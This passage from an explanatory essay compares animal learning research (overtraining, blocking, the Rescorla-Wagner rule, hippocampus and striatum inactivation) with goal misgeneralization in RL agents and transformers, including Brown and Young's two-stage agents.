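People clearly do form habits, so the failures probably have more to do with the experiments than with people. A few days of laboratory training may be too little compared with years of driving the same route home. Volunteers who have just learned that a snack is no longer worth anything may also realise that the experimenter wants to see whether they stop working for it. Either way, a procedure that makes a rat's behaviour habitual may not do the same for a different kind of learner.

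### A planner and a habit system

Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed an influential explanation for the effect of overtraining in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005). They assume that an animal has a planning system and a habit system, which correspond to model-based and model-free RL. Both systems estimate how likely each available action is to eventually lead to reward, and track how uncertain that estimate is. The animal acts on the less uncertain estimate.

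The planner learns what each action leads to and how good each outcome is. When the rat faces the lever, the planner works forward from pressing it, which drops a pellet into the tray, to going to the tray and eating the pellet, which is good. The rat can combine what it has learned about where pellets drop with what it knows about pellets, so the planner's estimates are fairly good after a few trials. But working through the steps strains memory and introduces errors that practice doesn't remove. Daw, Niv and Dayan represent this as extra uncertainty that accumulates with each step.

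The habit system stores one number for each action, its estimated value. Each time the rat acts, the system moves this number towards the reward received plus the stored value of the next situation. Value therefore spreads backwards from the food one step at a time, so going to the tray gains value before pressing the lever does. Early estimates are poor because each depends on other poor estimates. With enough training they become accurate, and the system can look them up without working anything out.

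A simplified version with invented numbers shows why control changes hands. Suppose that after n trials the uncertainty of each system's estimate, measured as a variance, is

planner: a/n + kc

habit system: b/n

The numbers a and b say how much uncertainty each system has after one trial of learning, with b larger than a because the habit system uses experience less efficiently. The number of steps from the action to the reward is k, and c is the error that the planner adds at each step. The habit system takes over once its variance is the smaller one, which happens when

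n > (b − a) / (kc).

If a is 1, b is 10, c is 0.05 and the reward is two steps away, the habit system takes over after 90 trials. Before that, devaluation changes the rat's behaviour at once, because the planner computes that pressing leads to a pellet and that pellets are now bad. After that, devaluation has no immediate effect, because the stored value of pressing still reflects the trials when the pellet was good and changes only when the rat presses and experiences the result.

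The formula also implies that the change should come later for actions close to the reward. An action one step away has a k of 1, so the planner keeps control of it for 180 trials, all else being equal. This fits experiments in which overtrained rats kept pressing a lever for devalued food but were less inclined to go to the tray. Splitting training between two levers that deliver different foods should also delay the change, because a rat that divides its trials equally needs 180 in all to get 90 on each. Rats trained this way often remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Daw, Niv and Dayan set out to explain both findings, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

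The same explanation covers the usual shift in the plus-maze if the planner produces the place strategy and the habit system produces the turn, as the devaluation experiments by Kosaki and colleagues suggest. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* also treats the shift between the probes on days 8 and 16 as a result that a computational model of the two brain systems should reproduce.

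The exceptions are harder to explain because, in the simplified version, control can pass from the planner to the habit system but never back while the maze stays the same. Rats in the water maze that begin by repeating the turn and end by going to the place make the opposite shift. Stress could explain this by making planning less reliable at the start, but it is a factor other than the amount of training.

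The experiment by Gardner and colleagues raises a different problem because the account could explain either outcome. A second choice that burdens memory lengthens the planner's calculation and ought to make it less certain, so the habit should take over sooner. But the rat may also get the second choice wrong, which makes the first choice less certain to end in food and slows the habit system's learning. The rats kept the place strategy, so the account requires the second effect to be larger. Nobody could have used the account to predict this without first measuring both uncertainties.

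For most of the RL agents discussed so far, the account predicts no shift from planning to habit. The CoinRun agent, for example, is model-free, so it has no planner for a habit to replace. If longer training changes which goal such an agent pursues, something other than this shift must be the cause.

### Longer training in neural networks

Abdel Sadek and colleagues report the longest relevant training runs on RL agents in an appendix on Cheese on a Dish, the game where the mouse should go to the cheese but may learn to go to the dish. Their main experiments in this game stopped after 200 million steps. In the appendix, they continued ordinary training to 1,500 million steps and the regret-based methods to 500 million, and tested the agents every 100 million steps on levels where the cheese and the dish were apart.

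When one training level in 1,000 was distinguishing, agents given ordinary training gradually stopped pursuing the dish after the first 200 million steps. The rarer such levels were, the less further training helped. Even after 1,500 million steps, agents given ordinary training were less robust than agents trained for 200 million steps with most of the regret-based methods. The researchers ran each condition with only three random seeds, so small differences between conditions may not be reliable.

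By a rough calculation, 200 million training steps contain at least 1.5 million episodes, since an episode lasts at most 128 steps. If one episode in 1,000 is on a distinguishing level, the agent meets at least about 1,500 of these levels. If one in 100,000 is, it meets perhaps 15, and even 1,500 million steps may bring only about 120. Longer training helped where it gave the agents many more episodes in which going to the dish reduced their reward.

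The situation is different for a rat overtrained on a dual-solution task, because the extra trials add no evidence against either strategy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute their result to longer training bringing an agent closer to the best possible average reward. If the proxy loses no reward in training, that explanation gives no reason to expect longer training to change the agent's goal in either direction.

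Networks that do not act offer a closer parallel to the rat. *In-context learning* is a network's ability to work out an answer from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh and colleagues studied how this ability develops in small versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each network received a series of labeled images, followed by one more image that it had to label.

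In training, each kind of image always had the same label, and the series usually included a labelled example of the same kind as the image the network had to label. The network could therefore answer correctly by copying the label from that example or by remembering it from earlier training, just as a rat can find the food by going to a particular place or by making a particular turn. To see which method a network was using, the researchers tested it on series with newly assigned labels, which it could get right only by using the examples, and on series with no matching example, which required memory.

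The networks first learned to use the examples in their input. As training continued, they gradually lost this ability and came to rely on what they had stored in their weights. They kept getting better at the training task throughout, so someone who watched only the training results would have missed the change. A penalty on large weights could make in-context learning last longer.

This looks much like the shift in the plus-maze. A flexible solution comes first, a fixed one replaces it, and only probes show the difference. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh et al., 2025) examines the cause and complicates the parallel. The networks ended up with a hybrid solution, recalling labels from their weights but still depending partly on the examples in the series. The hybrid competed with in-context learning and eventually displaced it, yet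 the two used some of the same parts of the network. In-context learning could not have appeared so quickly without the hybrid's slow development.

Using a simple mathematical model of the two solutions, the researchers found a version of the task in which in-context learning appeared and then persisted, so its loss was avoidable. The rats' shift also depends on the details of the task. But Daw, Niv and Dayan's account of the rats does not explain the networks' behaviour, since it involves two separate systems and a comparison of their uncertainty. The networks and the rats show a similar sequence of behaviour, but no common mechanism has been established.

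Neither line of research directly tests whether overtraining changes an agent's goal. The mouse in Cheese on a Dish has a goal, but its training included levels that counted against the proxy. The transformers were trained on a true dual-solution task, but they learned to give correct labels, not to pursue a goal. A direct test would train an RL agent only on non-distinguishing levels, continue well past the point where its reward stops rising, and save a copy of the network at regular intervals. Running each copy on distinguishing levels would show whether the agent's preference between the two goals had changed.

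## What was learned earlier, and in which order

Two rats can learn different things from the same training if one of them has already learned part of the task. Suppose a lamp and a poster both stand beside the food. A rat new to the maze will probably learn something about both. A rat that already knows the lamp marks the food may learn next to nothing about the poster, even though it sees the poster beside the food just as often. Psychologists call this *blocking*.

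The classic experiments on blocking used warning signals and shocks rather than mazes. In Kamin's (1967) *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, the shock follows the signal whatever the rat does. In a typical experiment, one group of rats first learns that signal A, perhaps a noise, predicts the shock. This group and a control group then receive A with a new signal, B, perhaps a light, followed by the same shock. When B later appears alone, the control rats show fear of it, while the rats that already knew A show little.

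Both groups had experienced B and the shock together equally often, so the number of pairings cannot explain the difference. Kamin proposed that an animal learns about a signal only if what follows is surprising. The shock did not surprise the first group, because A already predicted it. Restle's cue-counting model cannot produce this result, because in that model a relevant cue gains control even if the animal can already find the food without it.

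### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule in which a cue gains strength in proportion to the reward, or other outcome, that the animal does not yet predict:

ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the association between a cue and the outcome, and ΔV is how much it changes on one trial. λ is the total strength the outcome can support, and ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present. The *prediction error* is λ − ΣV. The learning rate α depends on the cue and is higher for more noticeable cues, while the learning rate β depends on the outcome. A cue's strength doesn't change on trials where the cue is absent.

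Rescorla and Wagner's rule predicts blocking because it calculates a single error from the sum of all the cues' predictions. *How common is a common error term?* calls this a "common error term". *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* explains that an earlier version of the rule calculated a separate error for each cue.

For example, suppose λ is 1 and α × β is 0.25 for both the lamp and the poster. One rat first has ten trials with the lamp alone. The lamp's strength rises from 0 to 0.25 on the first trial, 0.44 on the second, and 0.94 by the tenth. Later trials include both the lamp and the poster. The table compares this rat with one that sees both cues from the start, and with one that has the same early training but learns by the older rule.

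| Rat | Lamp's strength when the poster first appears | Poster's strength after 1 trial | After 2 trials | After 8 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New to the maze | 0 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Ten earlier trials with the lamp | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Ten earlier trials with the lamp, separate errors | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.90 |

The poster gains almost nothing for the second rat because the lamp leaves an error of only 0.06 for the two cues to share. Even for the new rat, the poster levels off at 0.5, half of what it would reach alone, an effect called overshadowing. If the lamp had a higher α than the poster, the lamp would gain more than half of the total.

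The rule also implies that a cue can lose strength even while the reward keeps coming. Suppose a rat learns about the lamp and the poster on separate trials until each has a strength of 1. When the two then appear together, they predict 2, but a single meal supports only 1, so the error is negative and both cues fall to 0.5. Rescorla tested this prediction and found that animals did respond less to each cue afterwards. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes this effect, called *overexpectation*, as evidence that unexpected reward, rather than reward as such, drives learning.

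Blocking is less dependable than its place in textbooks might suggest. *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect*, which relies on the effect, notes that some researchers have had trouble replicating it in rats. Its cause is also uncertain. Leising and Blaisdell describe experiments in which animals responded more to a blocked cue after the experimenters repeatedly presented the blocking cue without the outcome. Under the original rule, responses to the blocked cue should not have changed, because it was absent on those trials. One explanation is that the animals had learned about the blocked cue all along but did not act on it while a better predictor was available. Other researchers have revised the rule so that learning about a cue can change even when the cue is absent.

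### Blocking between landmarks

John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel's influential 1978 theory of navigation implies that landmarks should not block one another. According to the theory, a rat that notices something new in its surroundings explores it and adds it to its map, however well it can already find its way.

Rodrigo and colleagues tested this in 1997 by hanging landmarks above the edge of a water maze. As Leising and Blaisdell describe it, one group of rats learned the position of the hidden platform with landmarks A, B and C, then trained further with a fourth landmark, X. Control rats either had all four from the start or began with a different set. Both groups found the right part of the pool when tested with A, B and C. When X replaced C, the rats that had learned about X last did worse than the controls.

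Learning about one landmark can block later learning about another. Stahlman and Blaisdell (2009) found this in rats searching for food in an open field, and Cheng and Spetch had found it in honeybees in 2001. An object at the goal can also block learning about the whole room. *What Can We Learn About Navigation From Associative Learning?* (McGregor, 2020) describes a 1998 experiment in which Roberts and Pearce trained rats to swim to a platform with a beacon attached before letting them see the room. These rats later learned much less about the room cues than rats without the earlier training. In O'Keefe and Nadel's theory, following a beacon and building a map belong to different systems, so learning to follow the beacon should not have interfered with learning the room.

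Blocking disappeared in a 2005 version of the landmark experiment when Rodrigo, Arall and Chamizo added the new landmark and moved the platform at the same time. The old landmarks now pointed to the wrong place, so the rats had a new location to learn, and the new landmark could help them. An animal will therefore learn about a new cue more readily in a second stage of training if what it learned in the first stage no longer works.

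Earlier learning can also help an animal learn about a cue, or cause it to ignore the cue. In a 1999 experiment that McGregor describes, Prados, Redhead and Pearce trained rats to find a platform marked by a stick, with four landmarks around the pool. The landmarks stayed in place for some rats and changed position between trials for others. When the experimenters then removed the stick, rats that had trained with stable landmarks found the platform much faster than the others, even if the landmarks now stood in an unfamiliar arrangement. They had apparently learned to pay attention to the landmarks, which helped them learn where the platform was in the new arrangement.

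In experiments by Gibson and Shettleworth (2003), rats searched for nuts in a large arena. They quickly learned where the food was, and a beacon hardly interfered with this learning. But other rats, which had first learned to approach the beacon wherever it stood, had difficulty later when the beacon was gone and only the surroundings identified the food's location. A further experiment traced this difficulty to *learned irrelevance*, meaning that the rats had learned that the surroundings gave no information about the food.

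Moving the beacon around the arena discourages a proxy goal because a rat cannot succeed by going to one place, much as random coin positions prevent an agent from always succeeding by running right. The variation also made it harder for the rats to learn about places later, when places had become useful. Langosco and colleagues did not train their agents on a second task, so whether random coins have a similar after-effect on an RL agent is an open question.

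### A turn learned before a place

The plus-maze raises the question of whether places and turns can block each other as landmarks do. Gibson and Shettleworth (2005), in *Place versus response learning revisited*, studied this on a radial maze, which has arms leading out from a central platform. They trained rats with both place and response indicating the food, then rearranged the maze to test each kind of learning separately. The well-trained rats had learned both strongly.

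Three blocking experiments indicated that earlier response learning interferes with place learning. A rat that has already learned which way to turn for food may therefore learn less about where the food is, even if the place is now just as good a guide as the turn.

The two results are hard to explain together. If place and turn shared a single prediction error and started from zero, they would divide the available strength between them, as the lamp and the poster did. Strong learning of both suggests instead that two systems learn in parallel. *Context, emotion, and the strategic pursuit of goals* draws that conclusion from studies in which rats needed the hippocampus early in plus-maze training and a different brain region later. But if each system calculated its own error, learning the turn well would not reduce the place system's error, and we would not expect blocking.

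McGregor cites the 2005 experiments when he writes that there is little evidence that response and place learning compete. That reasonably describes the rats that learned both together, but it is hard to reconcile with the blocking experiments.

The conflict may disappear if the two kinds of learning share only part of their error, because each could then become strong without being wholly independent of the other. It may also disappear if half of the available strength is enough to send a rat into the correct arm almost every time, because a simple choice between arms would then not reveal that the two had competed.

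Learned irrelevance is a third possibility. To teach a rat only a turn, an experimenter has to hide the room or make places useless, as Tolman did when he moved the food for his response group. A rat that later ignores places might have learned to do so during that training, whether or not its turn already predicts the food. To separate this from blocking, an experiment needs a control group for which places are equally useless in the first stage but no turn predicts the food either.

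Whether early learning blocks later learning can depend on which cue came first. Holland, Asem and colleagues (2013) taught rats that either a lever sliding into the cage or a sound signalled food. A lever that rats already knew completely blocked learning about sounds, but a familiar sound blocked learning about the lever much less. In dual-solution mazes, many rats go to the place where they found food in training when tested early, but repeat the turn they learned when tested after more training. Early success with a place strategy evidently doesn't stop a turn strategy from later controlling behaviour. The Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot explain this shift, because once the rat fully expects the food, the prediction error is zero and neither strategy should gain or lose strength with further training.

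### Agents trained in two stages

An RL agent can also have earlier training when it starts a task, and an experimenter can train copies of the same agent on different second tasks. Brown and Young did this in May 2026 with agents that had to reach a coloured shape in an eight-by-eight maze. The maze layout changed every episode. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the shape and lost 0.1 for every other step, up to a limit of 200 steps.

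The objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), making 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different red or black goal for another 3 million steps. They left out blue in the second stage because the network receives blue and red in the same way, each through a single colour channel. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, the 108 agents of the main analysis. They trained another 190 agents with a *distractor* in the maze, an object that gave no reward, for a total of 298.

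The researchers tested each agent in a maze with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. They added one new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent ran 100 episodes with each pair.

Before asking what the agents preferred, Brown and Young had to check that they had consistent preferences, since training had never rewarded any particular choice between most of these objects. They gave each object a score and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

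P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time, A is 1 point above B. If it also chooses B over C 73% of the time, then A must be 2 points above C, and the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. An agent with circular preferences could not satisfy this formula.

The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs across all 298 agents. The agents therefore behaved coherently in unfamiliar situations, which is part of what distinguishes goal misgeneralization from incompetence. This does not show that they represented a ranking of objects anywhere, because a network that responds to each colour and shape with a fixed strength would also make consistent choices.

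How much a feature mattered depended partly on its salience, and shape usually outweighed colour. But the first stage of training also clearly affected the agents' preferences after the second. An agent trained to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still had a strong preference for blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross. Brown and Young found the same pattern across the two-stage agents when they compared training pipelines that differed only in one feature of the first goal.

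This persistence is less strange given that the second-stage mazes contained no blue diamonds. An agent that still valued them lost no reward, so no level in that stage distinguished between "reach the red cross" and "reach red crosses and blue diamonds". Reward does not penalize an agent for keeping a goal it never has the opportunity to pursue, though designers may assume that training on a new goal replaces the old one.

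The result closest to blocking came from goals that shared a feature. An agent that learned to reach a red diamond and then trained on a red cross came to value crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross, and its preference for red grew stronger instead. On average across the two-stage agents, the shared feature gained value and the new feature gained less than it otherwise would have.

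The training curves suggest why. Reward often dropped sharply when the goal changed, then recovered as the agent learned the new one. In some pipelines it didn't drop, because the new goal had a feature the agent already pursued. An agent that heads for anything red will reach a red cross without learning about crosses, just as a rat that uses the lamp to find food can do so without learning about the poster. Brown and Young connect their result to *gradient starvation*, in which the features a network learns easily reduce its training error so much that little error remains to drive learning about other features.

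The order of the goals also mattered when the goals shared a feature. A cross was often much less likely to be valued if it belonged to the second goal rather than the first. When the two goals had nothing in common, the researchers saw no strong effect of order.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training pipeline alone, using a method they call *latent policy gradients*. They say Rescorla's model of associative learning partly inspired it. The agent's network has 4.8 million adjustable parameters, but the method describes its preferences with only ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes in the tests. It simulates how training would change those numbers.

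In the simplest case, each feature has a value and an object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. If the object is alone in the maze, the model gives the probability that the agent reaches it as

P = e^v / (1 + e^v).

Training raises this probability in small steps. On its own, this would increase v forever, so the model also includes a reward for randomness, weighted by τ. The two effects balance when v equals 1/τ, which acts as a target value for the goal.

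The model also needs to represent that some features are easier to learn than others, and that learning about one feature can affect another. It does this with a table of numbers, S, the *saliency matrix*. If w is the list of ten numbers before a stage of training, and φ is a list that marks which features the goal has, then training to completion gives

new w = w + [(1/τ − φ·Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ.

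The expression φ·Sw is the goal's current value, so the numerator is how far it falls short of the target. The rest of the formula divides this shortfall among the goal's features according to their salience. Geometrically, all w that give the goal its target value form a flat surface, and training moves w to the nearest point on it. This move is called a *projection*. A second stage of training projects w onto a different surface, starting from where the first stage ended.

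Suppose all features are equally salient and do not affect one another, all values start at zero, and the target is 2. Each goal has two features, so each receives half of the shortfall. Training on a red cross starts with a shortfall of 2, so red and cross each gain a value of 1.

The next goal is a red ring, with a target value of 2. It already has a value of 1 because it is red, so the shortfall is 1. Red and ring gain 0.5 each, which brings the red ring to its target and leaves red at 1.5, ring at 0.5 and cross still at 1. The red cross was absent from this stage, but it now has a value of 2.5 because the value of red increased. The table shows the results for the reverse order and for a single stage.

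| Training | Red | Cross | Ring | Value of a red cross | Value of a red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Red ring only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

In both orders, the old goal has a higher value in the model than the newly learned one. An agent with the values in the third row, given a red cross and a red ring, would choose the cross 59% of the time and the ring 36%, and reach neither 5% of the time. At the end of training, its designers would see it reach the red ring reliably because no red cross was present. These numbers come from the simplified model, and real agents differ in how readily they learn each feature.

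When two goals share no feature, the order of training makes no difference. Training on a blue diamond and then on a red cross gives all four features a value of 1, as does the reverse order, so each goal has a total value of 2. This agrees with what Brown and Young observed.

The simplified example gives the same result as the Rescorla-Wagner rule with λ set to 2, equal learning rates and enough trials to bring the error to zero. Both methods divide the value not yet predicted among the features that are present and leave absent features unchanged. The poster in the earlier example gained far less than the ring does here because the lamp alone already predicted nearly all of the reward. Here, red had shared the first goal's value with the cross, so it could account for only half of the second goal's value and only partly blocked learning about the ring.

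The model can produce overexpectation. If the agent that learned the cross and then the ring returns to the red cross, it initially values it at 2.5, 0.5 above the target. Further training on the red cross would lower the values of red and cross by 0.25 each, so the value of the red ring would fall to 1.75.

Mixing the two goals should remove the effect of order. If training alternates between the red cross and the red ring until both stay at the target, the formula gives red a value of 1.33 and each shape 0.67, so the two goals have equal value. Brown and Young have not tested this prediction, since they always finished one goal before starting the next, but they could easily do so.

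Distractors also affect the simulated values, because the update raises the values of the goal's features and lowers those of the distractor's. If the goal is a red ring and the distractor a red cross, the two effects on the value of red nearly cancel once the agent always reaches one of the objects, while the value of ring rises and that of cross falls. Such a maze is a distinguishing level for an agent that goes to red things. Animals show something comparable in *conditioned inhibition*. If a lamp alone predicts food but the lamp with a poster does not, the Rescorla-Wagner rule gives the poster a negative strength.

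### How much the order matters

To find out which parts of the model were needed, Brown and Young compared it with one version that ignored the order of the stages and another that ignored everything except the last stage. The table gives each model's average error, where zero is a perfect prediction, and the share of clear preferences it predicted correctly. For the last column, they fitted the models to agents with one stage of training and then predicted the behaviour of agents with two.

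| Model | Error, all agents | Preferences predicted correctly | Error, two-stage agents predicted from one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 87.7% | 0.185 |
| Order ignored | 0.153 | 87.1% | 0.202 |
| Only the last stage counts | 0.204 | 77.3% | 0.264 |
| All outcomes equally likely | 0.368 | – | 0.378 |

The first stage matters, because predictions were much worse without it. Its position in the sequence matters much less on average, since the model that ignored order did almost as well as the full one. Brown and Young conclude that order has a real but small effect on the agents' preferences overall, and that their model may not yet capture it properly. The worked example depends entirely on order, so this is a serious caveat for anyone using it to predict an agent's behaviour.

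The last column favours the full model somewhat more. The two models are identical for agents with only one stage, so fitting them to such agents cannot adjust either model for order. The full model had a clearer advantage when the fitted models were then used to predict the effect of a second stage. Even there, including the contents of the first stage reduced the error almost four times as much as taking the stages in their proper order.

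Adding up feature values seems to work well for these agents. Even when Brown and Young fitted the values directly to each agent's choices, which shows how accurate any model of this kind could be, the error was 0.125. Their own model, which inferred the values from the training pipeline, achieved about nine tenths of the possible improvement over treating all outcomes as equally likely. But the objects were in fact combinations of a colour and a shape. A goal such as "open chests, and collect keys only when they are needed" is harder to divide into separate features, and the researchers acknowledge that their assumption may fail for such goals.

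All the agents shared one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. Each pipeline produced only one agent, from a single random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that the seed alone could change which object an agent pursued, so the agent that learned about the red diamond before the red cross might not be typical. The averages over many pipelines are better evidence, because the same effect was tested with many combinations of colours and shapes, but they don't show how much two agents from the same pipeline would differ.

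No agent was trained in more than two stages, and the stages were equally long. Developers of advanced AI systems use many stages, starting from a language model that already has tendencies of its own. Brown and Young suggest that earlier values might matter less after far more training, citing work on networks that kept changing long after they had learned their training examples. Under their formula, however, earlier values would not fade this way, because the values of absent features stay unchanged once the new goal reaches its target. Training the same two-stage agents for ten or a hundred times as long would show whether their old preferences last.

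## Two solutions held at once and what decides which one acts

Brown and Young's agents went on valuing objects that had disappeared from their mazes, but this showed only when they were tested with those objects present. A rat may also keep a solution it has stopped using. After long training on a dual-solution task, most rats make the old turn instead of going to the old place. They may have lost the place strategy, or they may still have it but not act on it. An ordinary probe trial can't show which, because the rat can enter only one arm.

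### Switching off one brain region

Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine Differentially Affects Expression of Place*, avoided this problem by switching off part of the rat's brain just before the probe. They trained rats to run from the same start box to the same baited arm, four times a day for 14 days. On days 8 and 16, they gave each rat one probe trial from the opposite start box. Three minutes before each probe, they injected either salt solution or lidocaine, an anaesthetic that temporarily stops the surrounding tissue from working, into both sides of the rat's brain.

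The injections went into either the hippocampus, which place learning depends on, or the outer part of the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the forebrain that researchers associate with habits. The caudate nucleus is part of the striatum, and later papers usually call its outer part the dorsolateral striatum. The table shows what each group of rats mostly did.

| Injection before the probe | Day 8 | Day 16 |
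|---|---|---|
| Salt solution | Old place | Old turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Old turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Old place | Old place |

The rats that received salt solution shifted from the place to the turn, as overtrained rats usually do. On day 16, however, rats with a silenced caudate nucleus went to the old place. They had no training trials in the three minutes between the injection and the probe, so they must have already known the place, even though rats with the same training and a working caudate nucleus were making the turn. In *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain*, Packard describes the place strategy as "un-masked".

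This inference is strong because lidocaine only blocks neural activity. If the experimenters had stimulated the hippocampus and the rats had then gone to the old place, the stimulation itself might have produced the behaviour. The probe leaves open whether the surviving solution was to go to a place or to head in a direction.

The place strategy's survival is also less surprising because every training run ended at the same place, so no trial penalised going there. The experiment shows that a solution can persist while another controls behaviour, but not that it would persist if training had penalised it.

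On day 8, the rats showed no preference when the hippocampus was silenced. If they had already had a usable turn strategy in reserve, they should have switched to it, as they later switched to the place strategy when the caudate nucleus was silenced. They apparently began with one good solution and acquired the second during further training. Goodman summarises this experiment and several later ones by saying that inactivating the hippocampus leads rats to use a response strategy, which fits day 16 here but not day 8. Each rat made only one choice per probe, though, so a group without a preference could consist of rats that were guessing or of two sets of rats with opposite habits.

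McGonagle and colleagues had suggested that an animal probably holds just one solution to a problem. This is hard to reconcile with the rats that returned to the old place on day 16, and with Gibson and Shettleworth's radial-maze experiments, in which well-trained rats showed both kinds of learning without any drug.

### A race between two learners

Daw, Niv and Dayan's account, in which a planner and a habit system compete on the certainty of their estimates, suggests that the older solution will survive. In the simplified version given earlier, the planner's uncertainty after n trials is a/n + kc, where kc is the error that planning adds, and the habit system's is b/n. If a is 1, b is 5 and kc is 0.1, the habit system takes over after 40 trials, between the first probe at 28 trials and the second at 56.

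| | Planner's uncertainty | Habit system's uncertainty | Which one acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 8 (28 trials) | 0.136 | 0.179 | Planner |
| Day 16 (56 trials) | 0.118 | 0.089 | Habit system |

The planner's estimate is slightly better on day 16 than on day 8. The planner has lost control only because the habit system has improved faster, so switching off the habit system should return control to a planner that still works well.

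The day 8 result with the hippocampus silenced fits less well. Whatever values one chooses, the habit system's uncertainty on day 8 must be less than twice the planner's for the habit to take over between the two probes. A habit that close to taking over should produce at least some preference for the turn. Perhaps it did, but one choice per rat was too little data to show it.

If the two systems are in a race, an experimenter should be able to change the winner by helping one of them. Packard's account describes a 1999 experiment that did this by injecting glutamate, a chemical messenger that can strengthen memory, into one of the two regions during the early part of training. The injections came after the day's trials, so they could affect how the rats stored what they had learned but not how they had run that day. Rats injected in the hippocampus mostly went to the old place on both day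 8 and day 16, while rats injected in the caudate nucleus mostly made the old turn on both days. Rats given salt solution shifted from place to turn as usual.

In the simplified model, reducing b from 5 to 3 moves the takeover from trial 40 to trial 20, before the first probe. Reducing the planning error from 0.1 to 0.06 moves it to about trial 67, after the second probe. The model didn't predict how large either effect of glutamate would be, but it shows how a treatment could change which solution acts in rats that all ran the same path to the same food for the same number of trials.

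Damage to a brain region can make an animal fail for many reasons, including weakness, poor eyesight or lack of appetite. Tolman's two plus-maze tasks help rule these out because they make similar demands on motivation, perception and movement. Goodman reviews studies in which damaging or inactivating the hippocampus slowed rats in the place task but not in the response task, while damage to the dorsolateral striatum slowed them only in the response task. A sick or sleepy rat should have done badly in both. In some experiments, rats with an inactivated hippocampus learned the response task faster than intact rats, possibly because place learning no longer interfered.

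The division between the two regions is not entirely clean. The dorsomedial striatum, the inner part of the same structure, seems to work with the hippocampus. Rats whose dorsomedial striatum is damaged before training rely more on the turn, as rats with hippocampal damage do. "Place" and "response" therefore don't each correspond to a single brain structure, and the evidence that a rat can hold two solutions is stronger than the evidence for where in the brain they are.

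### A platform that moves

The plus-maze offers a rat no visible object to run to, so it imperfectly models the agent that could go either to the cheese or to the corner. An experiment that McDonald and White published in 1994 is a closer match. *Multiple memory systems* (McDonald, Devan and Hong, 2004) describes the procedure. For 12 days, rats swam in a water maze to a platform that stayed in one location. The experimenters ran a four-day cycle three times. The platform was visible for the first three days of each cycle and hidden below the surface on the fourth, when the rats had to find it by using objects in the room.

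On day 13 the experimenters moved the visible platform to the opposite quarter of the pool. The rat started from a point on the edge equally far from the platform and its old location. Swimming to the platform corresponds to going to the cheese after it has moved, and swimming to the old location corresponds to going to the corner.

A rat that always swam to the same location would have succeeded on all 12 days of training, but one that could only swim towards a visible platform would have failed on the days when the platform was hidden. Training therefore gave the rats no reason to prefer the platform to its location, yet half of the undamaged rats went to the platform.

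| Group | Performance on hidden-platform days | Swam to the platform first | Swam to its old location first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | Normal | 4 | 4 |
| Hippocampal damage | Impaired | 8 | 2 |
| Damage to the dorsolateral striatum | Normal | 2 | 7 |

The two damaged groups went different ways. If the site of the damage made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise in only about 2% of such experiments. But there were only eight undamaged rats, and chance could easily produce the differences between them and each damaged group.

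These results are also weaker evidence for two coexisting solutions than the lidocaine results, because permanent damage that is present during training changes what an animal learns, while lidocaine just before the probe changes only what it can use. The rats with hippocampal damage had trouble on the hidden days, so many of them may have gone to the visible platform because they did not know the location. The rats with striatal damage did well on the visible days, but knowing the location was enough for that, so they may never have learned to approach the platform itself.

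The undamaged rats that chose the old location may have learned both solutions. After finding nothing there, they swam to the visible platform and climbed out. An experimenter who recorded only their first choice would have classified them as place learners and missed that they could also use the platform. But a rat in a pool might head for any exit it could see, whatever it had learned before.

An even split could mean that four rats firmly preferred the platform and four the location, or that all eight were undecided. Distinguishing these would require repeating the probe with the same rats, but the first probe teaches a rat that the old location is empty. Researchers could repeat the probe on an RL agent with fixed weights without this problem.

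McDonald and colleagues describe a later use of the same test that shows training performance may reveal little about which solution a rat will use. The rats were the adult offspring of mothers that had consumed a diet with a moderate amount of alcohol during pregnancy. Their learning curves on the ordinary hidden-platform task were virtually identical to those of control rats, whose mothers had eaten either ordinary food or an alcohol-free diet with the same number of calories. When the visible platform was moved, 11 of the 13 alcohol-exposed rats swam to it and 2 went to the old location. Of the 22 control rats, 13 swam to the platform.

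McDonald and colleagues take this as clear evidence that alcohol before birth had shifted the balance between the two memory systems. The numbers are too small to settle that, since chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction about one time in nine. The experiment is still useful as an illustration because it measures separately how well an animal does in training and which of its solutions acts when they conflict. These are easy to confuse but can vary independently.

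### Stress, hormones and sex

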